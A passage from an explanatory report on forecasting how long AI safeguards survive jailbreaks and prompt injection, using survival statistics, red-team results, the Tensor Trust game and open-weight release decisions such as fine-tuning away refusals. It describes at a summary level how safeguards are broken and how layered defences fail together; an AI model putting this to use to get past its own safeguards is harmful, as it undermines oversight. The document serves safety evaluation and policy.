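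How strongly a lack of published jailbreaks suggests that a safeguard has held therefore depends on the reporting rules, which can differ within one company. Anthropic lets anybody report hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement and publish them once both sides agree on timing, although it pays nothing. Its programme for reporting biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks pays but keeps the findings secret. For the same model, a year without a published hacking jailbreak is therefore better evidence that the safeguard has held than a year without a published biological one. For the biological safeguard, a forecaster should ask Anthropic how many reports it received under the non-disclosure agreement, how many it accepted, and how long it took to fix the problems.

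## Calculating the chance that the safeguard survives

The simplest way to forecast survival is to count past breaks. A better forecast also accounts for how long each defence lasted, how much work attackers have done, and the chance that a particular safeguard cannot be broken.

### Laplace's rule

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they examined in 2020, but thirteen cases can't make anyone certain about the fourteenth. Two centuries ago, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a correction that amounts to adding one imaginary break and one imaginary survival to the record. If s of n defences broke, the chance that the next one breaks is

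(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which here gives 14/15, or about 93%. The whole image-classifier record, with 39 failures in 41 cases, gives 40/43, which is also 93%.

The rule starts by assuming that every break rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so it puts the chance of a break in the first case at 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that this starting estimate is usually too high for events that have never happened. However, it is probably too low for AI safeguards.

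The 93% applies to defences that a skilled team chooses and then tries to break, so it is a poor guide to how a defence will fare if nobody attacks it. Publication also favours attackers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) notes that one new way to make a system fail is often enough for a paper, while a defence has to hold up against adaptive attacks. The survey papers it examined cited an average of 42 attack papers and 29 defence papers, but those counts don't measure how much this bias inflates the break rate.

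The 93% also doesn't apply to any specific period, so a defence that lasts a week counts the same as one that lasts ten years. It doesn't account for the effort needed to break a defence either. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a break that took only two and a half hours from the first look at the code.

### Survival curves

The Kaplan–Meier method accounts for both time and censored cases. Each time a safeguard breaks, the forecaster counts how many were unbroken and under observation just before, and calculates the share that survived that moment. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve.

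In a hypothetical group of eight safeguards, four broke, at 2, 5, 9 and 14 months. The other four were still unbroken when observation ended, perhaps because the developer replaced the model, at 3, 8, 12 and 18 months.

| Age at break | Unbroken and observed just before | Share surviving this break | Share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 5 months | 6 | 5/6 | 73% |
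| 9 months | 4 | 3/4 | 55% |
| 14 months | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |

The safeguard that left at 3 months counts among the eight in the first row because it survived the second month. It drops out after that because nobody knows what would have happened to it.

The estimated chance that the safeguard lasts a year is 55%. Dropping the four censored cases would leave four safeguards, three of which broke within a year, and lower the estimate to 25%. That estimate would be biased downwards because long-lived safeguards are the most likely to be unbroken when the record closes. Treating all four censored cases as permanent successes would give 63%.

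Of the seven prompt-injection defences that Deep and colleagues tested in long runs, five failed by round 277 and two lasted all 500 rounds. The survival curve levels off at 2/7, or 29%, but it would fall to zero if the two survivors were left out.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that safeguards that left the record were as likely to survive as those that stayed. This assumption fails if a developer retires a filter because someone privately reported a break. If the safeguard that left at 3 months had been broken then, the chance of lasting a year would be 47% instead of 55%. Researchers already use the method on software flaws. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) describes earlier work that treated the publication of an exploit as the moment of death.

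### A constant hazard of unknown size

A survival curve describes a whole class, so we need a model of hazard to update the forecast for one safeguard as it ages. The simplest model assumes that each safeguard's hazard is constant over time but varies between safeguards, and that the forecaster doesn't know the hazard of this one.

A Gamma(a, b) distribution is a convenient way to describe that uncertainty. The average hazard is a/b, and a smaller a means that safeguards in the class differ more from one another. If the safeguard goes unbroken for a time T, the distribution becomes Gamma(a, b + T), and the chance of surviving a further time t is

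((b + T) / (b + T + t))ᵃ

Suppose that a = 2 and b = 1 year, so the average hazard at launch is two breaks per year. The chance of surviving the next year is then 25% at launch, 44% after one unbroken year and 69% after four.

The safeguard itself has not improved over those four years. As Toby Ord explains in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), survival is evidence that something was robust all along, because something fragile would probably have failed by now.

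Uncertainty about the hazard raises the estimated chance of survival. If the forecaster knew that the hazard was exactly two per year, the chance of surviving the first year would be e⁻², or 14%. The Gamma model gives 25% because the hazard might be much lower than its average of two.

Gupta and Rana apply this formula to improvements in attacks on lattice cryptography. They start with a = 4 and b = 8 years, which implies a 14% chance of five years without an improvement. After nine years without one, the chance of five more rises to (17/22)⁴, or 36%. They call their prior illustrative and try others, with a between 2 and 6 and b between 4 and 16 years. These give chances from 14% to 69% after the same nine years.

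A forecaster can't avoid this sensitivity by getting the first year right. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a version of Laplace's rule in which the forecaster chooses the chance of the event in the first trial. That is better than accepting Laplace's 50%, but several priors can agree about the first year and then diverge:

| Prior | Next year, at launch | After one unbroken year | After four |
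|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known exactly (1.39 per year) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| a = 4, b = 2.41 years | 25% | 36% | 56% |
| a = 2, b = 1 year | 25% | 44% | 69% |
| a = 1, b = 0.33 years | 25% | 57% | 81% |

An unbroken year is therefore better evidence that a safeguard will last if safeguards in its class vary widely in how fragile they are. If they are all about equally fragile, it is very weak evidence. The record can help show how much they vary, because a class with a lot of variation produces many early breaks and a few very long survivors. With a dozen cases, though, several values of *a* will usually fit about equally well.

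### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

Some people would forecast from age alone. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued that we should not expect to come across a thing at a special moment in its life. If we are equally likely to meet it at any point, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life and will last at least as long again. More generally, the chance that it lasts a further time t is

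T / (T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) arrive at the same formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, while correcting a flaw in Laplace's rule, which gives different answers depending on how time is divided into trials. Suppose a safeguard has gone one year without a break. Laplace's rule puts its chance of surviving another year at about 67% if each trial is a year, but 52% if each trial is a month. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%, the value T/(T + t) gives when T and t are both one year.

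The formula is a strong form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. It is also the Gamma formula with a = 1 and b = 0, so it uses no information about comparable safeguards. It gives a safeguard a 50% chance of lasting another year after one year unbroken and an 80% chance after four years, not far from the Gamma results. But the chance it gives is zero at launch and only 0.3% after one day, which is far too low for a safeguard that passed months of testing before release.

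Gott's own predictions have a good record. Of the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, and Ord reports that all 42 closed within Gott's 95% intervals. But the intervals are very wide. For the musical *Cats*, according to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the interval ran from another 100 days to 415 years.

The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the argument itself. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), a sequel to that paper, he accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but argues that once we know a thing's age, its prospects depend on how long such things usually last. In 1999 he chose six dogs aged over ten and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that his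 rule applied only to a dog chosen at random. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

Caves would use Gott's rule only for something with no identifiable time scale, and safeguards have several. For example, circuit breakers lasted one or two months against outsiders, and developers often replace a model within a year. People also tend to ask about a safeguard at special moments, such as its launch or the week when rumours of a break begin.

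Ord is more sympathetic, and thinks age may be the best guide to remaining life when a forecaster knows nothing else. He shows that if someone keeps estimating, throughout the life of every member of a population, that its remaining life equals its present age, the estimate will be too high exactly as often as it is too low. It can still be badly wrong nearly every time for a particular group, such as old dogs or newborn babies.

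He also shows that a long record eventually stops helping if the hazard can't be lower than some minimum. Suppose a forecaster is sure that attackers will break even the best watermark at a rate of at least 0.2 per year. No number of unbroken years can then raise the chance of surviving the next one above e⁻⁰·², or 82%.

### Hazards that change

Attackers' effort varies, so a constant hazard per year is often a poor assumption, and a constant hazard per hour of skilled attack is more plausible. In the earlier example, people attacked the safeguard for 200 hours a year for four years, then AI raised the work done in the fifth year to the equivalent of 1,000 hours. With a = 2 and b = 1 year, the calendar version of the Gamma model gives a 69% chance of surviving the fifth year. If we count in hours instead, b is 200, T is 800 and t is 1,000, and the chance is 25%.

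Ord finds that the Lindy effect survives if each safeguard's hazard rises as a power of time, such as time squared, provided the forecaster is uncertain enough about how large the hazard is. If the hazard rises exponentially, the effect disappears. So if AI multiplied attackers' output by a constant factor every year, a long record without a break would eventually stop being a reason to expect the safeguard to last much longer.

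The hazard can also appear to fall even though no individual safeguard has become harder to break. Suppose there are 100 safeguards, half with an 80% chance of breaking each year and half with a 10% chance. In the first year 45% of them break. In the second year 23% of the survivors break, and in the third 13%, because most of the fragile ones had already broken.

AI agents seem to fail at a falling rate as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that comparing many different tasks can't show whether the hazard falls within a task or the tasks simply differ, but repeating the same task can. A developer could run a similar test by giving frozen copies of one safeguard to several teams and recording how long each takes to break it. The Gamma model already allows for the apparent fall in the hazard, so its cause makes little difference to next year's forecast, but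 it matters more to a developer who wants to know whether its patches are working.

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) fitted survival models to attacks on image classifiers in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*. They ran tens of thousands of experiments with networks of different depths, several simple defences and six kinds of attack. Their models measure time as the computing time an attack needs, which is often seconds. On CIFAR-10 data held back from the fitting, a constant-hazard model gave failure probabilities that were wrong by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 2 for a Weibull model, which lets the hazard rise or fall steadily.

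In this study, a classifier counts as broken if finding an adversarial image takes less time than the developer spent training on each image. By that standard, every configuration did very badly against the two simplest gradient attacks. Deeper networks lasted a little longer, mainly because they took longer to process each query. The study left out adversarial training, the one unproven defence with a good record, because it was too slow to test on that scale.

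*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts rounds of hostile conversation, and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the strategies an attacker has tried. *Helpful to a Fault* also estimates how much a change of language multiplies the hazard, allowing for some harmful requests being harder to get through than others. All three papers are useful for comparing safeguards under a fixed set of attacks. None can predict when someone will think of a new attack, and new attacks broke most of the defences in the public record.

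### Safeguards that may be sound

Each model so far assumes that the safeguard will break eventually. But some safeguards may be sound, meaning that no attacker within the threat model can break them. Laplace's rule can't represent this, because it gives a probability of zero that a safeguard will survive every future attack, however many it has already survived.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed assigning a separate probability to the possibility that a rule has no exceptions (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, 2023). For a safeguard, that means no comparable attack will ever break it. Suppose a safeguard has survived ten comparable attacks and faces eleven more. Laplace's rule gives it a 50% chance of surviving them all. Haldane's method raises this to 96% if we start, as he did, with a 50% chance that there are no exceptions. That starting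 chance is far too high for AI safeguards. Starting from 5% gives 68%.

Attacks also differ in strength. Let s be the chance that the safeguard is sound, and let q be the power of an attack, the share of breakable safeguards that it would break. If the attack fails, the chance that the safeguard is sound rises to

s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − q))

If 50 of 1,000 safeguards are sound, a strong attack with a power of 90% breaks 855 of the 950 breakable ones and leaves 95. Of the 145 safeguards that survive, 50 are sound, so the chance that a surviving safeguard is sound rises from 5% to 34%. A second, independent attack of the same power leaves about 10 breakable safeguards and raises the chance to 84%. If the first attack had instead been weak, with a power of 20%, it would have left 760 breakable safeguards and raised the chance only from 5% to 6%.

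The jump to 84% depends heavily on the two teams being independent. If both rely on the same techniques, they will miss many of the same flaws, so the second team will be less likely to break a safeguard that the first team failed to break.

| Share of the first team's misses that the second team would break | Chance of soundness after both fail |
|---|---|
| 90% (independent) | 84% |
| 50% | 51% |
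| 20% | 40% |
| None (identical blind spots) | 34% |

A forecaster will rarely know the figure in the left-hand column, but two teams that read the same papers and use the same tools are probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Adding a team with a different background can be more useful than adding a better team with the same background as the first.

Very high results deserve particular suspicion. A third independent failure to break the safeguard would raise the chance that it is sound to 98%, but only if the model is right about the attackers. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it does, and that a very low risk estimate is suspect when the argument is more likely to be flawed than the event is to happen. Suppose a calculation gives a 1% risk of a break but has a 10% chance of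 being badly wrong, in which case the risk is 50%. The overall risk is then about 6%, and most of it comes from the possible mistake.

### One safeguard under two reference classes

Suppose a company runs an activation monitor like Fable 5's on a hosted model. Nobody has published a universal jailbreak in its first six months. One outside team has tried to break it and failed, and we would expect that team to break 60% of breakable safeguards of this kind. What is the chance that nobody will publish a universal jailbreak in the next year?

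One possible class contains other activation monitors and circuit breakers, and another contains classifiers on hosted models, which have lasted longer. The inputs in the first two rows are invented, but chosen to be consistent with those records.

| | Monitors and circuit breakers | Hosted classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of soundness at launch | 2% | 10% |
| Hazard if breakable | a = 2, b = 0.5 years | a = 2, b = 2 years |
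| Breakable safeguard lasts six months | 25% | 64% |
| It also survives the outside team | 10% | 26% |
| Chance of soundness now | 17% | 30% |
| Breakable safeguard lasts another year | 25% | 51% |
| No published break in the next year | 38% | 66% |

The third row comes from the Gamma formula with T = 0 and t = 0.5 years. The fourth row is the third multiplied by 40%, the chance that the outside team misses a flaw. The fifth row uses the soundness formula, with the fourth row in place of 1 − q. For the first class, the final answer is 17% + 83% × 25%, or 38%.

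The forecaster should report a chance of survival of 38% to 66%, say which class produced each figure, and list the inputs. The true chance could lie outside this range, so it isn't a confidence interval. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* recommends averaging over several ways of building the class so that no single choice dominates. That would give 52% here, which is reasonable for someone who has to enter one number in a forecasting contest, but an official deciding about a release needs both figures.

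Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Monitors and circuit breakers | Hosted classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 66% |
| Ignore the outside team's failure | 31% | 58% |
| Attackers do three times as much work next year | 22% | 45% |
| No safeguard of this kind is sound | 25% | 51% |
| 10% chance of soundness at launch in both classes | 64% | 66% |

The last row is the most troubling because raising the first class's chance of soundness from 2% to 10% almost closes the gap between the two classes, and 10% is consistent with the record. If 10% of defences were sound, thirteen attempts would still produce thirteen breaks about a quarter of the time. When a forecast depends this much on a number nobody can measure, another strong, independent attack is more useful than further work on the model.

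The outside team's failure suggests that the safeguard, if it is breakable, is one of the harder ones to break. The calculation doesn't account for this, so the chance of survival it gives is slightly too low. But it also leaves out unpublished breaks, so it overstates the chance that nobody has a working jailbreak.

### Scoring the forecast

One outcome cannot prove a 38% forecast of survival right or wrong. The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with survival counted as 1 and a break as 0. Lower scores are better. If the safeguard breaks, the 38% forecast scores 0.14 and the 66% forecast scores 0.44. If it survives, they score 0.38 and 0.12. A forecaster whose average is 0.25 or higher has done no better than someone who always says 50%, who scores 0.25 every time.

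The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who gave a safeguard a 99% chance of surviving receives a penalty of 4.6 if it breaks, compared with 0.7 for one who said 50%. The logarithmic score is therefore a good choice when a confident mistake would do serious harm.

Judging a forecasting method takes many forecasts. If a testing body gives each of fifty safeguards a 70% chance of lasting a year, about 35 should last, but anything from 29 to 41 would be unsurprising even if 70% were the correct probability for each. The range is wider if the safeguards share a mechanism. Gupta and Rana allow for this in their survival model by assigning a shared risk factor to cryptographic ideas that fall to related techniques.

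A model can rank safeguards correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. On CIFAR-10, Meyers and colleagues' Weibull and log-normal models were almost equally good at predicting which of two cases would fail first, with scores of 0.92 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-back data, however, the log-normal model's failure probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 2 for the Weibull model. A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two filters, but a regulator who has set a minimum chance of survival needs accurate probabilities.

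Many forecasts will never be fully tested, because the developer will replace the safeguard before anyone breaks it. Discarding those forecasts would repeat the mistake of dropping censored cases. Forecasters can reduce the problem by recording a chance of survival at three, six and twelve months when they make the forecast. If the developer withdraws the safeguard after eight months, they can still score the first two figures.

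## Deciding whether to release a model that depends on the safeguard

Whether to release a model depends on how likely its safeguard is to last, how long attackers can use a break, and how much harm they can do in that time. A forecast that the safeguard has a 38% to 66% chance of lasting a year covers only the first of these. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can repair the safeguard or switch the model off, but it can do neither once it has published the weights, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out.

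### Exposure after a break

Exposure here means the expected time during which attackers have a working break. Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of breaking in any year (a hazard of ln 2, or about 0.69 breaks per year) and the developer is planning for three years.

If the model is hosted and the developer repairs each break within two weeks, three years will bring about 2.1 breaks. The exposure is

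2.1 × 2/52 ≈ 0.08 years

or about a month. If the weights are public, the first break is permanent, so exposure depends on how early it comes. The chance that it has happened by year t is 1 − 2⁻ᵗ. Adding this up over the three years gives

3 − (1 − 2⁻³) / ln 2 ≈ 1.74 years

The same safeguard, with the same chance of breaking, leaves the open-weight model exposed for about 22 times as long.

That advantage depends on the developer finding out about the break. The two weeks don't start until somebody notices it.

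| Time from break to repair | Expected exposure over three years |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.08 years |
| Three months | 0.43 years |
| Six months | 0.72 years |
| One year | 1.11 years |
| Never | 1.74 years |

With a six-month delay, the open-weight model's exposure is only 2.4 times the hosted model's. A developer with a delay that long gains more from faster detection than from a somewhat better safeguard, because cutting the delay to two weeks reduces exposure to a ninth, while halving the hazard reduces it by less than half.

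The comparison understates the risk of open weights because it uses the same hazard for both models. Attackers who have the weights can also fine-tune them, and *A Few Steps Further (2026)* is another paper in which defences against fine-tuning erode under continued training. If the safeguard broke on the first day, the model would be exposed for the full three years. But an old model becomes less useful to attackers once better ones are freely available, so the third year of exposure may do less harm than the first.

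The first weeks may also do less harm than later ones. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a hosted model that could help novices cause a large-scale disaster. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.) They calculate the expected harm per year as

a × D × P

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, and P is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Safeguards reduce P by using up the attacker's time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model needs 30 days of work to reach a 5% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60. The novice then needs 90 days to reach 5%, and many will give up sooner. A universal jailbreak saves the 60 days, but the other 30 remain.

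Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation with illustrative inputs, in which the risk passed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak. A developer that repairs breaks within a month would therefore stay below the limit. The researchers call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and say it would be too long if a user could do the damage in a few days. This is more likely to be a problem with hacking than with biological weapons, which take longer to make, but an exposure of 1.74 years is long enough for either.

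### How much a repair helps

The analysis so far has assumed that each repair is perfect. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied what happened to real defences after a breach, using data from a game called Tensor Trust. Each player writes instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, and other players try to talk the model into granting access. Players can read every attack made on their account. The data cover 563,349 attacks between June 2023 and February 2024.

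When the owner changed the defence within a week of a breach, attacks from the same family (near copies of the text that had got in) succeeded 52% of the time between the breach and the change, and 22% of the time afterwards. When the owner changed nothing, the rate was 55%. The same families kept succeeding about a quarter of the time against other players, so the fall was not simply due to the attacks becoming less effective in general. The 52% and 22% come from partly different accounts, but the fall was almost the same, from 54% to 24%, in the 218 cases with attacks both before and after the change.

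Most breaches led to no repair. The owner returned to the game within a week in only 27% of cases, though 78% of those who returned changed the defence. Even after the change, the exact text that had caused the breach still worked 36% of the time, down from 86%.

These figures don't transfer directly to a commercial model. The players were defending virtual money with a few lines of text and models from 2023, and they chose when to make changes. Anthropic has paid staff and can train a new classifier, as it did for Fable 5. But a commercial repair aimed at one attack can probably also leave some of its variants working. If a repair reduced the attack's success rate only as much as the players' changes did, and we count a day at 42% of the original success rate as 42% of a day of exposure, the hosted model's exposure would rise from one month to about nine. A developer should therefore test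 a repair against rewritten versions of the attack before considering the break fixed.

Breaks also spread through their victims. Within a week of being beaten by an attack, players had reused it against somebody else 10% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks they had never received. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether incident reports could describe the technique without printing the attack's full text. Withholding the text might slow the spread, but it might also slow repairs by others who need the details.

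### Layers that fail together

A developer may reply that the model doesn't depend on a single safeguard. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two layers fail, and ρ the correlation between their failures. Both fail with a probability of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers of safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 25% when their failures are independent (ρ = 0) and 40% when the correlation is 0.6. It rises to 50% when they share all their weaknesses (ρ = 1), in which case the second layer adds no protection.

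In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmful requests to measure this overlap in three ways. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. The safeguards included two activation probes, a filter for unusual text and a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies requests and answers.

In one experiment, researchers attacked each layer separately and compared which requests got through. Pairs of layers had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of layers was clearly above that level, so the experiment does not show that any two mechanisms share a blind spot. The cause matters less for a release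 decision, since layers that fail on the same easy requests still fail together.

Next, they tested every layer with the same 800 attack prompts. Four of the seven layers each let at least 770 through and left the model's answers unchanged, so these four gave almost no protection against these attacks.

Finally, they attacked the layers as a working system. The guard model was so much stronger than the rest that they also tested the other six without it:

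| Way of estimating what six layers let through | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate failure rates | 14% |
| Count requests that beat every layer separately | 47% |
| Attack all six layers together | 57% |
| Use only the best single layer | 65% |

A developer who assumed that the layers fail independently would have expected 14% of harmful requests to get through, but 57% did. Five extra layers improved on the best one by only 7.4 percentage points. All seven layers together let through 2%, but nearly all of that protection came from the guard model, which let through 3% of requests under one attack and 19% under another that made a thirtieth as many attempts. The seven layers also refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the model alone.

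The layers in this experiment were mostly weak, the models were small and old, and each attack was a single message. The two stages around Fable 5 are probably much better. The experiment also measured failures per request, not the chance that someone breaks a layer within a year. Its result is still a good reason not to multiply failure rates without evidence that the layers fail independently. A forecaster without that evidence should report both 25% and 50% in the two-layer example, and the developer should pay testers to attack the whole system.

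### Assuming that the safeguard fails

A developer can avoid much of this forecasting by assuming the safeguard will fail and asking whether the result would be tolerable. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, Google DeepMind separates safety cases based on inability, where the model can't cause the harm, from those based on safeguards that have survived testing. The first kind doesn't require an estimate of how long a safeguard will last.

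OpenAI used this approach before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

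The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" capability. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four outside biology tests, the two models did about equally well on average. The hacking training made little difference, and like o3, gpt-oss solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's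 *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

This result supports an open release much better than a refusal rate does, because it still holds after somebody removes the refusals. But it is only as good as the attempt to make the model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that they did not try putting back the hazardous documents filtered out of the original training data. Later attackers will also have better tools, so the worst case for a fixed set of weights can get worse after release.

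Outsiders could check only part of the decision. METR (2025), a testing organisation, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent. The sixth was to set out clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the severe harm it wants to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but this definition does not include a test score that would be too high. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication.

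OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well. The team had fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds.

Such a comparison can justify one release but is unsafe as the only rule for a series of releases. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the best existing open-weight model, the last is 63% more capable than the original model, even though each step looked small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also judging the absolute risk.

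Thinking Machines, an AI company led by Mira Murati, took a similar approach in July 2026 with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. It trained versions that would comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models already gave. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company published Inkling's weights first and held back Inkling-Small's until testing was complete.

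Neither company claimed that its model was at the frontier, which made the worst case easier to accept. For a model as good at hacking as Fable 5, the same test might well show that the worst case is unacceptable. Publishing the weights would then mean relying on a safeguard that nobody can repair.

### The cost of holding back

Keeping a model closed has disadvantages too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)*, by the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists what people can do with open weights. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study the model's internals. Hospitals and others with sensitive data can run it on their own machines. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it, and defenders can use it to find flaws without depending on a few suppliers. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it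 has an interest in making these arguments, but most of the benefits are real, and hosted access provides only some of them.

A rough rule puts the two sides together. Let b be the extra benefit per year from publishing the weights instead of hosting the model, and H the harm from a year of exposure. Over three years, with two-week repairs, publishing is better if

3b > (1.74 − 0.08) × H

or if b is more than about 55% of H. With repairs that take six months, the figure falls to 34%, because the hosted model is then less safe. If worst-case testing shows that H is close to zero, even a modest benefit is enough, and the safeguard's lifetime hardly matters. If H includes a small chance of mass casualties, b would have to be enormous. Nobody can measure either quantity well, but the rule shows which disagreements matter. People who disagree about H can agree completely about the chance of a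 break and still reach opposite decisions.

The rule leaves out the option of hosting the model first and releasing the weights later. Releasing them cannot be undone. If a safeguard has a 50% chance of being broken each year, it has a 29% chance of being broken during six months of hosting, and the developer could learn of the break while repair was still possible. Waiting would forgo half a year of b. However, a hosted trial mostly tests attacks made by sending text and provides little evidence about fine-tuning. Hosted fine-tuning, where customers train the model but the company keeps the weights, is a closer test. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, recommends it as an intermediate stage.

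Delay can also make people less safe. Defenders need access to a capable model to learn what attackers will be able to do with it, so Thinking Machines argues that the stages of a release should move quickly enough that defenders' findings are still relevant. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning attacks take so much compute that it is hard to evaluate the thousands of models on sites such as Hugging Face. It therefore makes sense to reserve the full procedure for models near the frontier. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI likewise recommends only simplified evaluation for releases well below the frontier.

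### A release procedure

The developer should settle most of the following before it sees the test results, when it has less reason to bend the rules.

1. Set the limit. Write down which capabilities would be intolerable without a safeguard and which test results would show them. Publishing the limit, or at least giving it to outside reviewers in advance, avoids the problem METR had with gpt-oss.

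2. Test the worst case. Remove the refusals, fine-tune the model for the most dangerous tasks and give it good tools. If the result is tolerable both in absolute terms and compared with what is already available, the developer can publish the weights without relying on the safeguard.

3. Attack the safeguards together. If the worst case is intolerable, the model should stay hosted, and release depends on the whole set of safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends a testing team separate from the people who built them, to avoid shared blind spots, with extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might spend.

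4. Widen access in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* also proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Each stage needs a condition for moving on and another for stopping. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked these out, and without them a staged release can become a slow release with a fixed ending.

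5. Look for breaks and practise repairing them. Clymer and colleagues would keep testers at work throughout deployment, let them search online forums, and buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price is within a novice's reach. The developer should also record how long each repair takes, because the exposure calculation depends on it.

6. Give the safety claim an expiry date. After that date the developer must renew the claim with new evidence or restrict access.

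The hazard and the required confidence determine when a developer must renew its claim that the safeguard is unbroken. With even odds of a break per year, the chance that the safeguard is still unbroken falls below 95% after 27 days and below 90% after 55, so a developer that wants 90% confidence should renew the claim about every eight weeks. Clymer and colleagues' safety case similarly extends only one month ahead, because it has to cover the time the developer needs to respond.

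Some events should end the claim early. An evaluation of a fixed model remains valid until the next update, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. That is true of what the model can do, but attackers can learn new methods while the model stays the same. The list of events therefore has to cover changes outside the company:

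| Event | Response for a hosted model | Response for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports a universal jailbreak, publicly or privately | Repair it by the deadline or restrict access | Warn defenders and the sites that host copies |
| Researchers break a similar safeguard elsewhere | Try the attack immediately | Try it, and hold the next release if it works |
| The developer changes the training, the tools or the type of access | Retest the affected parts before launch | Retest before publishing the new version |
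| Attackers get much better or cheaper tools | Recalculate the hazard and shorten the expiry date | Repeat the worst-case fine-tuning |
| Monitoring fails or a reporting channel closes | Recalculate exposure with late detection | Look for dangerous modified copies by other means |

The third row follows the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, which calls for new tests after any material change to training data, methods, architecture, agent abilities or release mode.

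None of the responses in the right-hand column removes the model from circulation. An expiry date can change what the developer publishes next, but the old weights will still be available when the claim expires. Before publishing, the developer should therefore ask whether it would accept the public having the same model with no safeguard. If it would not, a claim that the safeguard will last eight weeks does not justify the release.

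## Writing rules that depend on safeguards

Legislatures cannot rewrite a statute every eight weeks, which is how often a developer can renew a safety claim. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duty to mark AI-generated content began to apply in August 2026. Between those dates, researchers broke the circuit breakers defence within two months of its publication.

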